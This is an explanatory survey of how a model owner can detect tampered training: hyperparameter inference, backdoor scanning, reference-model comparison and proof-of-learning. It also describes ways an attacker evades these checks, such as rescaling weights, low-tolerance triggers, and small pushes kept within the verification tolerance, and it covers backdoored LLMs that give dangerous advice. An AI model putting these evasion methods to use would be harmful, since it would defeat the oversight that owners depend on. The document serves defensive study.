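A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. To achieve this, the program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the average gradient. The noise usually lowers accuracy, so a company has a reason to claim this protection without providing it.

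Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy*, trained two sets of 80,000 small image classifiers, one set fully connected and the other convolutional. Half of the networks were trained with differential privacy. Another classifier then had to identify which ones, using only seven statistics for each group of weights, such as the average and the spread. On new networks trained on the same dataset, it was right 99.5% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given the networks' ordinary hyperparameters instead of their weights was right exactly 50% of the time, so those settings did not reveal which networks used differential privacy.

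Accuracy was lower on networks unlike those used to build the classifiers. For fully connected networks trained on a different dataset, it was between 88% and 99.6%. When the researchers applied classifiers built on fully connected networks to convolutional ones, using only the last layer, accuracy fell to between 71% and 85%. It was clearly higher when they applied classifiers built on convolutional networks to fully connected ones.

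Jiménez López and colleagues overstate what their method can do when they conclude that a third party could use it to certify that a model is differentially private. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and a procedure without it could produce the same weights. A dishonest company might be able to fool the classifier by training normally and adding noise to the weights afterwards, which the study did not test. The classifier also gives only a yes or no, while the strength of the protection depends on ε.

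### What curvature reveals about the learning rate

The classifiers find patterns without explaining them, but the learning rate, η, also leaves a trace with a known cause in the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the traffic-sign example, the curvature for each feature is its average square, λ_i, and every step multiplies the gap between the weight and its best value by 1 − ηλ_i. The gap shrinks only if ηλ_i is less than 2, so training can't settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05.

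This argument gives only an upper limit, but Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that neural networks often reach it. When they used the whole dataset for every update, the largest curvature tended to rise during training to about 2/η and then stay there. A largest curvature of 40 in a finished model would therefore suggest a learning rate near 0.05.

Most real training runs depart from these conditions in ways that make the estimate unreliable:

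- Small batches add noise, which usually keeps the curvature below 2/η by an amount that depends on the batch size.
- Momentum raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is the share of the previous update that carries over. With β = 0.9, a curvature of 40 would suggest a learning rate of 0.095.
- Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the limit applies to the curvature after the same scaling. The scaling depends on running averages, which a company may not deliver with the weights.
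- Developers often lower the learning rate during training. The limit then rises, and the curvature may not catch up before training ends.
- In classification, curvature can fall late in training as the model becomes more confident. For a two-class model that gives the correct answer a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%.

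Measuring the curvature also requires the training data and the loss function. The customer may have both, but an outside buyer of the model usually won't.

A dishonest trainer could also change the curvature after training without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model computes a · b · x, and its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. Any weights with a · b = 1 fit the example, and at those weights the largest curvature of the squared-error loss is a² + b². With a = b = 1, the largest curvature is 2, which suggests a learning rate of 1. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is about 100, which suggests a learning rate of 0.02. Both models give the same output for every input.

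The same trick works in ReLU networks. The trainer multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. This could make a model look as if it had been trained at a lower learning rate than it was. It would also disturb the weight statistics that the classifiers rely on.

### Weight size and memorisation

Weight decay shrinks the weights, so small weights may be a sign of strong weight decay, but they may also be a sign of a short run. In the traffic-sign example, the weight for snow ends at 9% of its best value with a weight-decay strength of 0.1. It also reaches 9% without weight decay after about 95 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The weight for colour would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 91% of its best value with weight decay and almost 100% after the short run. But the customer would have to know the best values, and finding them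 means training the model again. The low R² for the L2 penalty in the table is consistent with this difficulty.

Memorisation is a possible sign of extra epochs. An owner could compare the model's loss on its training examples with its loss on similar examples it has never seen, and a large gap would suggest that the model had gone through the data many times. Larger models and models trained on data with many duplicates also memorise more, so to estimate the number of epochs, the owner would need to compare the gap with the gap in similar models trained for a known number of epochs.

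### Testing the order of the training data

Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model derives from another. A developer who suspects that someone else's chatbot is a copy of her model can check whether it assigns higher probabilities to the texts her model saw later in training. To do this, she needs a record of the order in which her model saw them.

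Their statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. The developer ranks n texts by their position in training and by the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives them (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the text). If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of text i and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four texts came in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they rank 2, 1, 3 and 4 in likelihood, counting from the lowest. Then ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the developer shuffled her texts at random and the suspect model is unrelated to her training run, ρ should be close to zero.

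The real correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. It converts ρ into

t = ρ · √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up the p-value, the probability of a value at least this high if the two were unrelated. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 texts give a t of about 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence at all. A million texts give a t of about 10 and a p-value of about 10^−23. Some texts are simply easier to predict than others, so the researchers also subtract the log-likelihood that an unrelated model gives each text. This cut the number of queries they needed by about a factor of ten.

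The test covered 41 models that people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose training data and order are public. The original models had between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. The three Pythia models with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting the original training text.

The trace also survives further training. The final OLMo model still showed the order of the data in its first epoch after training on another 544 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a p-value below 10^−10. A customer can run a version of the test without the weights if the model returns only text.

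### Using the order test to check a recipe

According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with duplicate documents removed. Using the test, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10^−60) that it was actually trained on the version with duplicates. The discrepancy concerns the data rather than a training setting, and an innocent mix-up would explain it. But it shows that someone can detect a false statement about a large model's training without repeating the run.

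The paper does not try the test on a tampered order. In principle, the test could expose a company that declared one random order and used a completely different one, because the likelihoods would not correlate with the declared order. A missing correlation could also mean that the customer used too few texts or that later training had hidden the effect of the order. The customer would need to compare the result with that of a similar model known to have followed its declared order.

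Small changes would be much harder to find. If the correlation ρ is 0.0100 for an untampered run and an attacker moves 1% of the texts to random positions, ρ would fall to about 0.0099. With a million texts, chance alone moves ρ by about 0.001, ten times as much as the attack does. The batch-order backdoor may need only a few chosen batches, so a version of it for language models could leave ρ almost unchanged.

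A company could also choose a harmful order and then declare it truthfully. The test would confirm that the company used it. To prevent this, the customer has to pick the random order before training begins.

Another experiment suggests that the order of the data in the last part of training leaves its own trace. For that part, the developers of OLMo 2 had trained three copies of a model on the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the training data, in three different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues took 640 tokens of text from one copy and compared the probabilities that each copy assigned to it. The median p-value for telling the copies apart was 0.006 for models with 1 billion weights and 0.001 for models with 7 billion, though results varied widely because there were only two copies for comparison. The order of the last examples can affect how fairly a model treats different groups,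 so a check on this part of training would be useful, but the customer would have to repeat the end of the run as well as inspect the finished model.

### Whether an attacker would be noticed

In the survey *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) examine how one attacker can make another's attack easier, for instance by poisoning the data so that the model leaks more about the people the data describes. They leave hyperparameters out of their framework because, they write in a footnote, the first attacker "cannot meaningfully manipulate hyperparameters without detection".

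The footnote names the number of attributes in the data, the size of the training set and the capacity of the model as hyperparameters. Under the definitions used here, these belong to the data and the architecture, and a customer can check some of them easily. For example, a customer would notice at once if a model that should have 8 billion weights had 6 billion. The footnote doesn't mention the learning rate, the number of epochs or the weight decay, none of which a customer can read off the weights in this way.

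Duddu and colleagues also rely partly on limited access, noting in the footnote that people who supply or own the data can't change the model's hyperparameters. This is often true, but it doesn't apply to an insider or a cloud company that runs the training. They report no experiment on detecting such changes, so the footnote is an assumption that keeps their framework manageable. The assumption is reasonable for model size, but the weak predictions of learning rate and weight decay don't support extending it to those settings.

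### Why a mismatch does not prove malice

Even reliable evidence of an undeclared setting would not show why someone used it. Developers often change settings and may forget to update the documentation. The public description of the Pythia model, for example, was wrong, but there was no sign of sabotage.

False alarms are also a problem when few companies lie. Suppose 10,000 companies claim to have used differential privacy and 100 of them are lying. A classifier that is right 99.7% of the time for both groups would flag nearly all the liars and about 30 honest companies, so nearly a quarter of the flagged companies would be honest. Classifiers built on fully connected networks and applied to convolutional ones reached 85% accuracy at best. At that accuracy, a classifier would flag 85 liars and 1,485 honest companies. A mismatch between the claimed and inferred settings is therefore a good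 reason to ask for the training log, but not enough evidence to accuse a company of lying.

Weights that match the declared recipe don't rule out tampering either. The recipe itself may be harmful, since a company can truthfully declare 20 epochs of fine-tuning that wear away a model's safety training. An attacker can also tamper with training without changing any declared number. The malicious loss code in the blind backdoor attack works with the owner's optimizer and learning rate, and DropoutAttack keeps to the declared dropout rate. Scanning the model for backdoors might still reveal something in these cases, but estimating its hyperparameters would not. However, no efficient test of the weights can detect the cosine backdoor if the underlying lattice problem is hard.

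## Testing the finished model for unwanted behaviour

An owner who can't find out how a company trained a model can still test how the model behaves. These tests check for the harm itself, so they can work whether the harm came from the loss code, the data order or a poisoned dataset. However, each test detects only the kinds of harm it was designed to detect.

### Accuracy by class and by group

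The simplest test is to measure performance separately for each class. In one DropoutAttack experiment, where the attacker chose which units dropout switched off, precision for apples fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% without the attack.

Luck in the choice of test images can also produce a gap. If the true precision is p and the model assigns n test images to the class, the typical size of the chance error, or standard error, is

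SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An honestly trained model labels about 100 of the 10,000 test images as apples. With p = 0.817, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the gap of 34.6 points is about nine standard errors. Overall accuracy uses all 10,000 images, so its standard error is smaller, at 0.5 points, but it changed by 0.3 points, which is less than one standard error.

The owner has to check both precision and recall. In this experiment, recall for apples rose from 80.2% to 98.0%, which on its own would look like an improvement. The test set also needs a realistic mix of classes. The attacked model mistook about 1.1% of the non-apple images for apples. If half the test images were apples, its precision would be 98.9%, compared with 99.8% for the untampered model, and the attack would be easy to miss.

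Nine standard errors rule out luck in the test images, but honest models also differ from one another because of their random seeds. If precision varies between honest runs with a standard deviation of σ, the total uncertainty is

√(SE² + σ²)

With σ = 5 points, this comes to 6.4 points, and the gap is still more than five times as large. With σ = 15 points, it comes to 15.5 points, and the gap is only 2.2 times as large, which would be weak evidence from a search through 100 classes.

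To find out how much honest runs vary, the owner can train reference models with the same data and settings but different seeds. If the owner tests them all on the same images as the suspect model, the spread of their results alone can be used to judge that model. Five reference models give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their precision varied by 5 points, a gap as large as the one for apples would occur by chance in about one in 600 classes, assuming a normal distribution. An owner who checked 100 classes would see such a gap in about 15% of honest models. With 20 reference models, this would almost never happen.

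The same arithmetic applies to the model's accuracy on groups, which an attacker can shift by choosing the data order at the end of training. Accuracy on small groups is hard to measure. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is night or whether it is snowing, give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten images of each. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for each combination would be 9.5 points. An attacker could pick a combination that the owner never tests or can't measure well.

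Yuan and colleagues concede that complete statistical testing could detect every attack of this kind, since every attack changes the model's behaviour, but such testing would require test data and correct answers for everything the model might do. They add that an attacker can weaken the attack to make it harder to detect.

### Why normal test data rarely expose a backdoor

Testing each class separately works for DropoutAttack because the damage appears on ordinary images, which a backdoor with a trigger barely affects. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses this effect for a very simple classifier with two equally common classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a share π of the examples in one class and changes their labels.

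The loss of overall accuracy is proportional to π², so it is tiny when π is small. The poison changes the accuracy on each class in proportion to π, but one class becomes slightly easier to recognise and the other slightly harder, so the changes cancel in the average. Testing each class separately should therefore reveal more than overall accuracy does. But if π is 1%, the change in each class may well be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

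### How trigger inversion works

The owner can search for a trigger rather than wait for one to turn up in the test data. One way to do this, called trigger inversion, is to look for a small change that makes the model give the same answer to many different inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, as the first method of this type.

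The owner starts with some clean images and a candidate answer, y_t, such as "speed limit 100". The search then adjusts two things. The pattern p is a picture to paste over each image, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the pattern shows through. A pixel with a mask value of 0 keeps its original colour, and one with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour. The search solves

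minimise over m and p: Σ ℓ(y_t, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ · Σ|m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the model and ℓ is the loss, which is small when the model outputs y_t. The last term is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one. Gradient descent changes only the mask and the pattern, not the model's weights, but the owner still needs access to the weights to compute the gradients.

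The owner repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. A backdoor gives the model a "shortcut" from other classes to the attacker's answer, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) puts it, so the mask for that answer should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse measures this with

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

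MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

For example, ten classes might need masks of size 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 95. The median is 81 and the MAD is 8. The class with a mask of 12 has an index of 69/11.9 = 5.8, so the owner would suspect a backdoor that leads to that class. The next smallest mask, 60, has an index of 1.8 and passes.

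A threshold of 2 can cause false alarms. If the mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. At least one class would then look suspicious in about a fifth of clean models with ten classes and about 90% of those with 100.

### What trigger inversion assumes

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small, fixed pattern triggers the backdoor on most images and that only one or a few classes have a backdoor. If every class had one, all the masks might be small and none would stand out.

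The search can also find natural backdoors, which nobody planted. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues searched an ordinary ImageNet model for a pattern that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. They found one that changed 822 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 70% of new turtle pictures. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar problem in a CIFAR-10 model, where the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered for "aeroplane" looked like an aeroplane. Such a pattern changes the model's answer for an understandable reason, so it isn't evidence of tampering. The paper proposes first repairing a copy of the model, then using that copy to guide the search.

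Neural Cleanse can also miss the best trigger. For the same turtles and kangaroos, its trigger changed 27,000 pixels and worked only 28% of the time. Tao and colleagues attribute this to multiplying the mask by the pattern, which gives the loss many local minima where the search can get stuck. Their method drops the mask and directly limits the number of pixels that change. Substituting it into K-Arm, a leading scanner, raised accuracy by 2% from close to 90% on 300 models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection.

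The improved search also found some backdoors without a fixed patch. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. Neural Cleanse gave four WaNet models anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, below its threshold, while the new method gave them 2.25 to 3.15. Tao and colleagues report the same contrast for the blind backdoor attack, in which malicious loss code plants the trigger and also trains the model to pass existing scanners. The blind attack result is direct evidence that an owner can sometimes detect tampering with training settings by searching the finished model for its effect.

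The computing time depends on the number of searches. Some backdoors affect only one original class, so a thorough owner has to search every pair of original class and false answer. A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. At the four minutes per pair that Tao and colleagues report for ImageNet, checking all 999,000 would take a single machine more than seven years.

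### Why the search often succeeds, and when it fails

In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues ask why trigger inversion works as well as it does. They observe that backdoors from poisoned data and from altered loss functions usually respond to many variations of the trigger as well as to the exact pattern. Triggers tend to be simple shapes, and a model may recognise a slightly damaged trigger more reliably than a slightly damaged picture of a cat.

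Suppose, for example, that the trigger is a single number between 0 and 1, and the search succeeds only if it starts within the range of values that work. Ten random starts have an 89% chance of success if this range is 0.2 wide, but only a 2% chance if it is 0.002 wide. A narrower range also requires smaller search steps, because a large step could jump over it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each of ten backdoor attacks tolerated changes to its trigger. They trained ten clean and ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack. Differences in tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the attacks.

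They then showed that a backdoor can work without this tolerance. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the range over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Pixel is the method of Tao and colleagues.

| Detector | Ordinary backdoors | Backdoors with little tolerance |
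|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 65.2–79.9% | 52.5–58.8% |
| Pixel | 69.6–91.8% | 61.4–80.2% |

Against backdoors with little tolerance, Neural Cleanse was only slightly better than guessing, and Pixel also became less reliable. All seven attacks used poisoned training examples, so the figures don't show how well either detector would find a trigger planted through the data order or random numbers.

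The main alternative to inversion is weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has a chapter on each approach. According to Zhu and colleagues, inversion methods won nine of the eleven rounds of the TrojAI competition, and weight analysis won the other two. Zhu and colleagues also tested five methods that examine weights or internal activity, and found AUCs between 58% and 73% for ordinary versions of the attacks. These figures probably understate how well such methods usually work, because the researchers chose attacks already known to evade them.

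### Comparing a model with honest references

A semantic backdoor responds to a kind of object instead of a pattern. For example, someone could train a model to classify any picture of fruit as a horse. No single patch of pixels will reveal this kind of backdoor.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model using a dataset and settings the authority knows. The authority also trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones on its own machines. The clean models differ in their starting weights and data order, so they show how much honest training runs vary.

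The authority gives the same images to two models and compares their logits, the scores they assign to each class before converting them into probabilities. For score lists z_1 and z_2, the distance is

1 − ⟨z_1, z_2⟩ / (‖z_1‖ · ‖z_2‖)

Scores of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a distance of zero, because the second model is more confident but its scores are in the same proportions. Scores of (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 3) have a distance of 0.19. The authority computes this distance for every image and, in the version that worked best overall, uses the standard deviation of the results as the distance between the two models. The suspect model's overall score is its median distance from the clean models, and a high score suggests a backdoor.

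The authority uses its own 28 models to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J:

J = share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

Youden's J is 0 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. A detector that catches 13 of 14 backdoored models and passes 13 of 14 clean ones scores 0.86.

Berta and colleagues measured performance by leaving out one model at a time and classifying it using the others. They planted each backdoor by adding images from an unrelated class to the training data. In some tests, the authority requested adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it. The table gives J for ordinary training and for the milder of two levels of adversarial training. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes.

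| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison, using test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

K-Arm searches for small triggers, so its failure here is unsurprising. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's answers stay the same when brightness changes. With only 28 models, the true J could be as low as 0.80 even with a perfect score.

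Detection depends heavily on the choice of images. On a face-recognition task, J was 0.71 with training images but only 0.07 with images generated to resemble possible backdoor inputs. A harder test included companies that knew the detection method and tried to evade it. They used poisoned data and an altered loss that kept the model's answers close to those of a clean one. In this test the generated images worked best, with a J of 0.72, equivalent to 86% correct decisions, compared with 0.48 for ordinary test images.

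Unlike trigger inversion, the comparison doesn't depend on one class standing out. When Berta and colleagues planted a backdoor in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the comparison had a J of 1.00, while SODA, a detector that looks for an unusual class, had a J of at most 0.21.

Berta and colleagues warn that their method could flag a clean model if a company trained it for fewer epochs than agreed. This might help an owner worried about tampered settings, since the method could flag any unauthorised change that moves the model's answers far enough. Berta and colleagues didn't test this, and a flag would not show which setting had changed.

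The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. It also requires the training data and the agreed settings, so it cannot be used on models that a company trains on private data. If the agreed settings themselves cause harmful behaviour, the reference models will behave the same way and the comparison will not detect the problem.

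### Features that language-model backdoors share

An owner of a large language model can rarely afford dozens of reference models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) instead looked for internal activity that different backdoors share. They studied six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The backdoors' effects included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and giving dangerous advice if the prompt named a certain country.

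They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express the activity in a model's layer as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its clean original, then listed the ten features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors.

The features also appear to help cause the behaviour. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of three backdoors by 44% to 96%, and the researchers hadn't used any of the three to find that feature. Strengthening another made the model misjudge the sentiment of 89% of prompts without a trigger.

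Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on a single backdoor, using ten features to recognise triggered prompts, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. On Qwen3-32B, a simpler probe for misaligned behaviour did better, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with the classifier's 0.66.

The classifier detects prompts that activate a backdoor, so it cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before anyone uses a trigger. It would also raise many false alarms in daily use. An AUC of about 0.8 is consistent with catching 70% of triggered prompts while flagging 25% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if 100 prompts in a million contained a trigger, the owner would get 70 correct warnings and about 250,000 false ones.

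Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, but one came from editing the weights directly, and the shared features had much less influence in that case. If backdoors planted through tampered settings work differently inside the model, the classifier may miss them too.

### Backdoors from data order, dropout and random numbers

Evidence on tampered settings is scarce apart from the tests on the blind attack, which trains on altered examples. Nobody seems to have run these detectors on the batch-order backdoor, which uses only genuine examples. Its more successful trigger covers the whole picture, so a search for a small mask could easily miss it. A comparison with reference models might do better, but this is a guess.

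DropoutAttack plants no trigger for inversion to recover. Its neuron separation variant pushes uncertain images towards one class, so inversion might find a smaller mask than usual for that class, but measuring precision is a more direct way to find the bias. Inversion would probably also miss the triggerless backdoor that dropout activates, because no pattern in the image activates it.

For tampered random numbers, the evidence is mostly theoretical. The statistical comparisons that Collins and colleagues ran weren't tests of the detectors described here.

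### What a clean scan shows

Suppose an owner believes there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. A scanner catches 80% of backdoors of the kind it was designed for and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the model passes, the chance of such a backdoor falls to

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

This reduction is useful, but it depends on the 80% detection rate, and such rates usually come from tests on poisoned data. If the scanner caught only 10% of backdoors planted through the data order, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has one from 1% to about 0.95%.

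Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a model with the cosine backdoor from an honestly trained one. A scanner would therefore flag backdoored and clean models equally often. A clean scan would leave the owner's estimate at 1%, and adding more scanners would not lower it.

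## Re-running and verifying the training

Checking the training run can reveal tampering that scans of the finished model may miss, such as the altered random numbers behind the cosine backdoor. But repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, and two runs rarely give exactly the same weights even without tampering.

### Repeating part of the run on other servers

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a client who has little computing power but can hire several cloud companies. One company trains the whole model in stretches of k updates and returns the weights after each stretch. For m of these stretches, the client also sends the starting weights, data and settings to n − 1 other companies, which train for the same k updates. The client then measures how much the n resulting models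 differ.

Sixteen models form 120 pairs. If eight of the companies are honest, 28 of these pairs consist of two honest models, and the distance between the models should be small and about the same in each of these pairs. The client therefore finds the 28 distances with the smallest spread and assumes they come from the honest pairs. The client then uses a statistical test to check whether seven of the main company's distances to other models could belong to this group.

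Comparing the weights directly was unsafe, because a malicious server could lower its learning rate until its weights barely changed. The researchers instead used a measure called Zest, which hides random parts of reference images and compares how each model's answers change. Attackers who knew the exact reference images still failed to make a backdoored model pass for an honestly trained one.

In the main experiments, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different backdoor, trained image classifiers. Over 15 such tests, the method identified 239 of 240 servers correctly. Its one error was flagging an honest server, so it detected all 120 malicious ones. It also identified all five servers correctly in a small test with a text classifier. Zest works only for classifiers, so the method would need a different measure for chatbots.

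Neural Cleanse, the trigger search described earlier, did much worse when the malicious server used a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples. At a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. This shows that changing the learning rate can hide a backdoor, although the poisoned examples still planted it.

The extra training comes to m · k · (n − 1) updates. If an attacker tampers with one update out of T, the chance that the client has it repeated is m · k/T. The extra training, as a multiple of the original run, is this chance multiplied by n − 1. With 16 companies, a 20% chance of repeating the tampered update requires the equivalent of three additional training runs, and certainty requires 15. Hiring fewer companies is cheaper, but the standard version needs about six honest ones to exceed 95% accuracy.

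The method also assumes that the client knows the minimum share of honest companies, and that the malicious ones don't collude or use the same backdoor. In one test, a malicious server returned the same backdoored model five times alongside ten honest results. The method still caught it, but Jia, Wyllie and colleagues warn of many errors if malicious servers equal or outnumber honest ones. Even without colluding, most companies could install the same corrupted library. Their models would then share a backdoor, and the client would mistake them for the honest group.

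According to a footnote in the paper, a harmful data order would also make a server stand out, but this wasn't tested in the experiments. When the learning rate was ten times higher, honest models differed too much for the method to work reliably. An insider might therefore weaken the check by raising the rate in the client's own instructions.

### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning needs only a trainer and a verifier. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to help companies prove that they had trained a disputed model, and to check work done by hired machines. During training, the trainer saves the weights every k updates and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. The trainer then signs the record and encrypts it for the verifier.

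To check a stretch, the verifier loads the saved weights W_t and repeats the next k updates with the recorded batches and settings. If this gives W′_{t+k}, the verifier accepts the stretch when

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d is a distance, such as the Euclidean distance, and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round the result of each addition, and different processors add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. Such differences grow over thousands of updates.

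Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this growth on a CIFAR-10 model, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.001 after one repeated update and 0.955 after a repeat of the entire 200-epoch run, so the honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained one would. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to compare short stretches of training, with a tolerance above the honest error and well below 1.

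To save work, the verifier repeats only the Q intervals between saved weights that show the largest changes in each epoch, on the theory that forged records contain large jumps. With 390 updates per epoch and weights saved every 39 updates, checking one interval per epoch means repeating a tenth of the run.

The verifier also tests whether the starting weights in each layer follow the distribution the trainer claims. This test can expose a trainer who starts from an already trained model. It would miss the shift attack, which only rearranges the starting weights.

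### How a cheat can use the tolerance

The best-known criticism, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), comes from a team that includes several of the method's inventors. They first examined an earlier attack, in which a cheat invents saved weights so close together that every step falls within the tolerance. They found that it worked only if the cheat could choose a long interval between checks, which the verifier can prevent. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different verification settings.

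One weakness they identify is a fixed tolerance. Suppose the recorded change in two weights is (0, 3), but the verifier's repeat gives (3, 0). The distance between them is 4.2, so a tolerance of 5 would accept the step even though the two changes are at right angles. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the change:

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change and g′ the repeated one. The limit in the example is now 3, so the verifier rejects the step. In general, this rule rejects any pair of changes more than 60 degrees apart. It stopped all the attacks known at the time, but there was no proof that it would stop every attack, because nobody has an exact model of hardware noise.

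Checking only the steps with the largest changes creates another weakness, because a cheat can carry out those steps genuinely and put the false ones among the steps with smaller changes, which the verifier never repeats.

These attacks forge a record for a stolen model using less computation than training it would take. Someone who tampers with a real run has a different aim and may be willing to do all the computation. They could add a small push to the weights in every stretch, within the tolerance. Over 1,000 stretches, pushes in the same direction add up to 1,000 times one push if the gradient doesn't oppose them, while random errors of the same size typically add up to only about 32 times one error. The malicious update rule described earlier, which pulls the weights towards a chosen target, could work this way. This is an inference. A verifier who averaged the errors over many stretches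 might notice their shared direction.

A verifier who repeats only a sample of the training also has a good chance of missing a brief attack. In the data-ordering experiments, three to five batches were sometimes enough to change a model's answer for a chosen picture. If the verifier repeats a random tenth of the stretches of training, and an attack uses five batches that each fall in a different stretch, the chance of repeating at least one of those batches is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

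### Cheaper tests of the training record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded to the known attacks with tests cheap enough to cover every stretch. Their main test relies on the tendency of a model to fit examples it has just seen slightly better than comparable unseen ones. For an example d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

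M is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on a given passage. If these losses are 3.2 and 3.1, M is 0.1. In a genuine training record, M should rise sharply in the first weights saved after the model trained on that passage.

In an experiment on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the test exposed fake weights placed along a straight line between two real checkpoints, even with only 1% of the training data. It also exposed records that joined two separate runs. The new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, though the verifier still has to repeat any suspicious stretches of training.

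The test cannot find examples that the trainer secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know what they are. But when the researchers added 5% computer code to the ordinary text in one stretch of training, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and re-running that stretch confirmed that the training didn't match the trainer's report.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't catch small additions of data, including those that plant a backdoor. They also suggest that a trainer might disguise a large change by tampering with the learning rate, temporarily setting it lower than the record states, but they didn't test this. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before the run.

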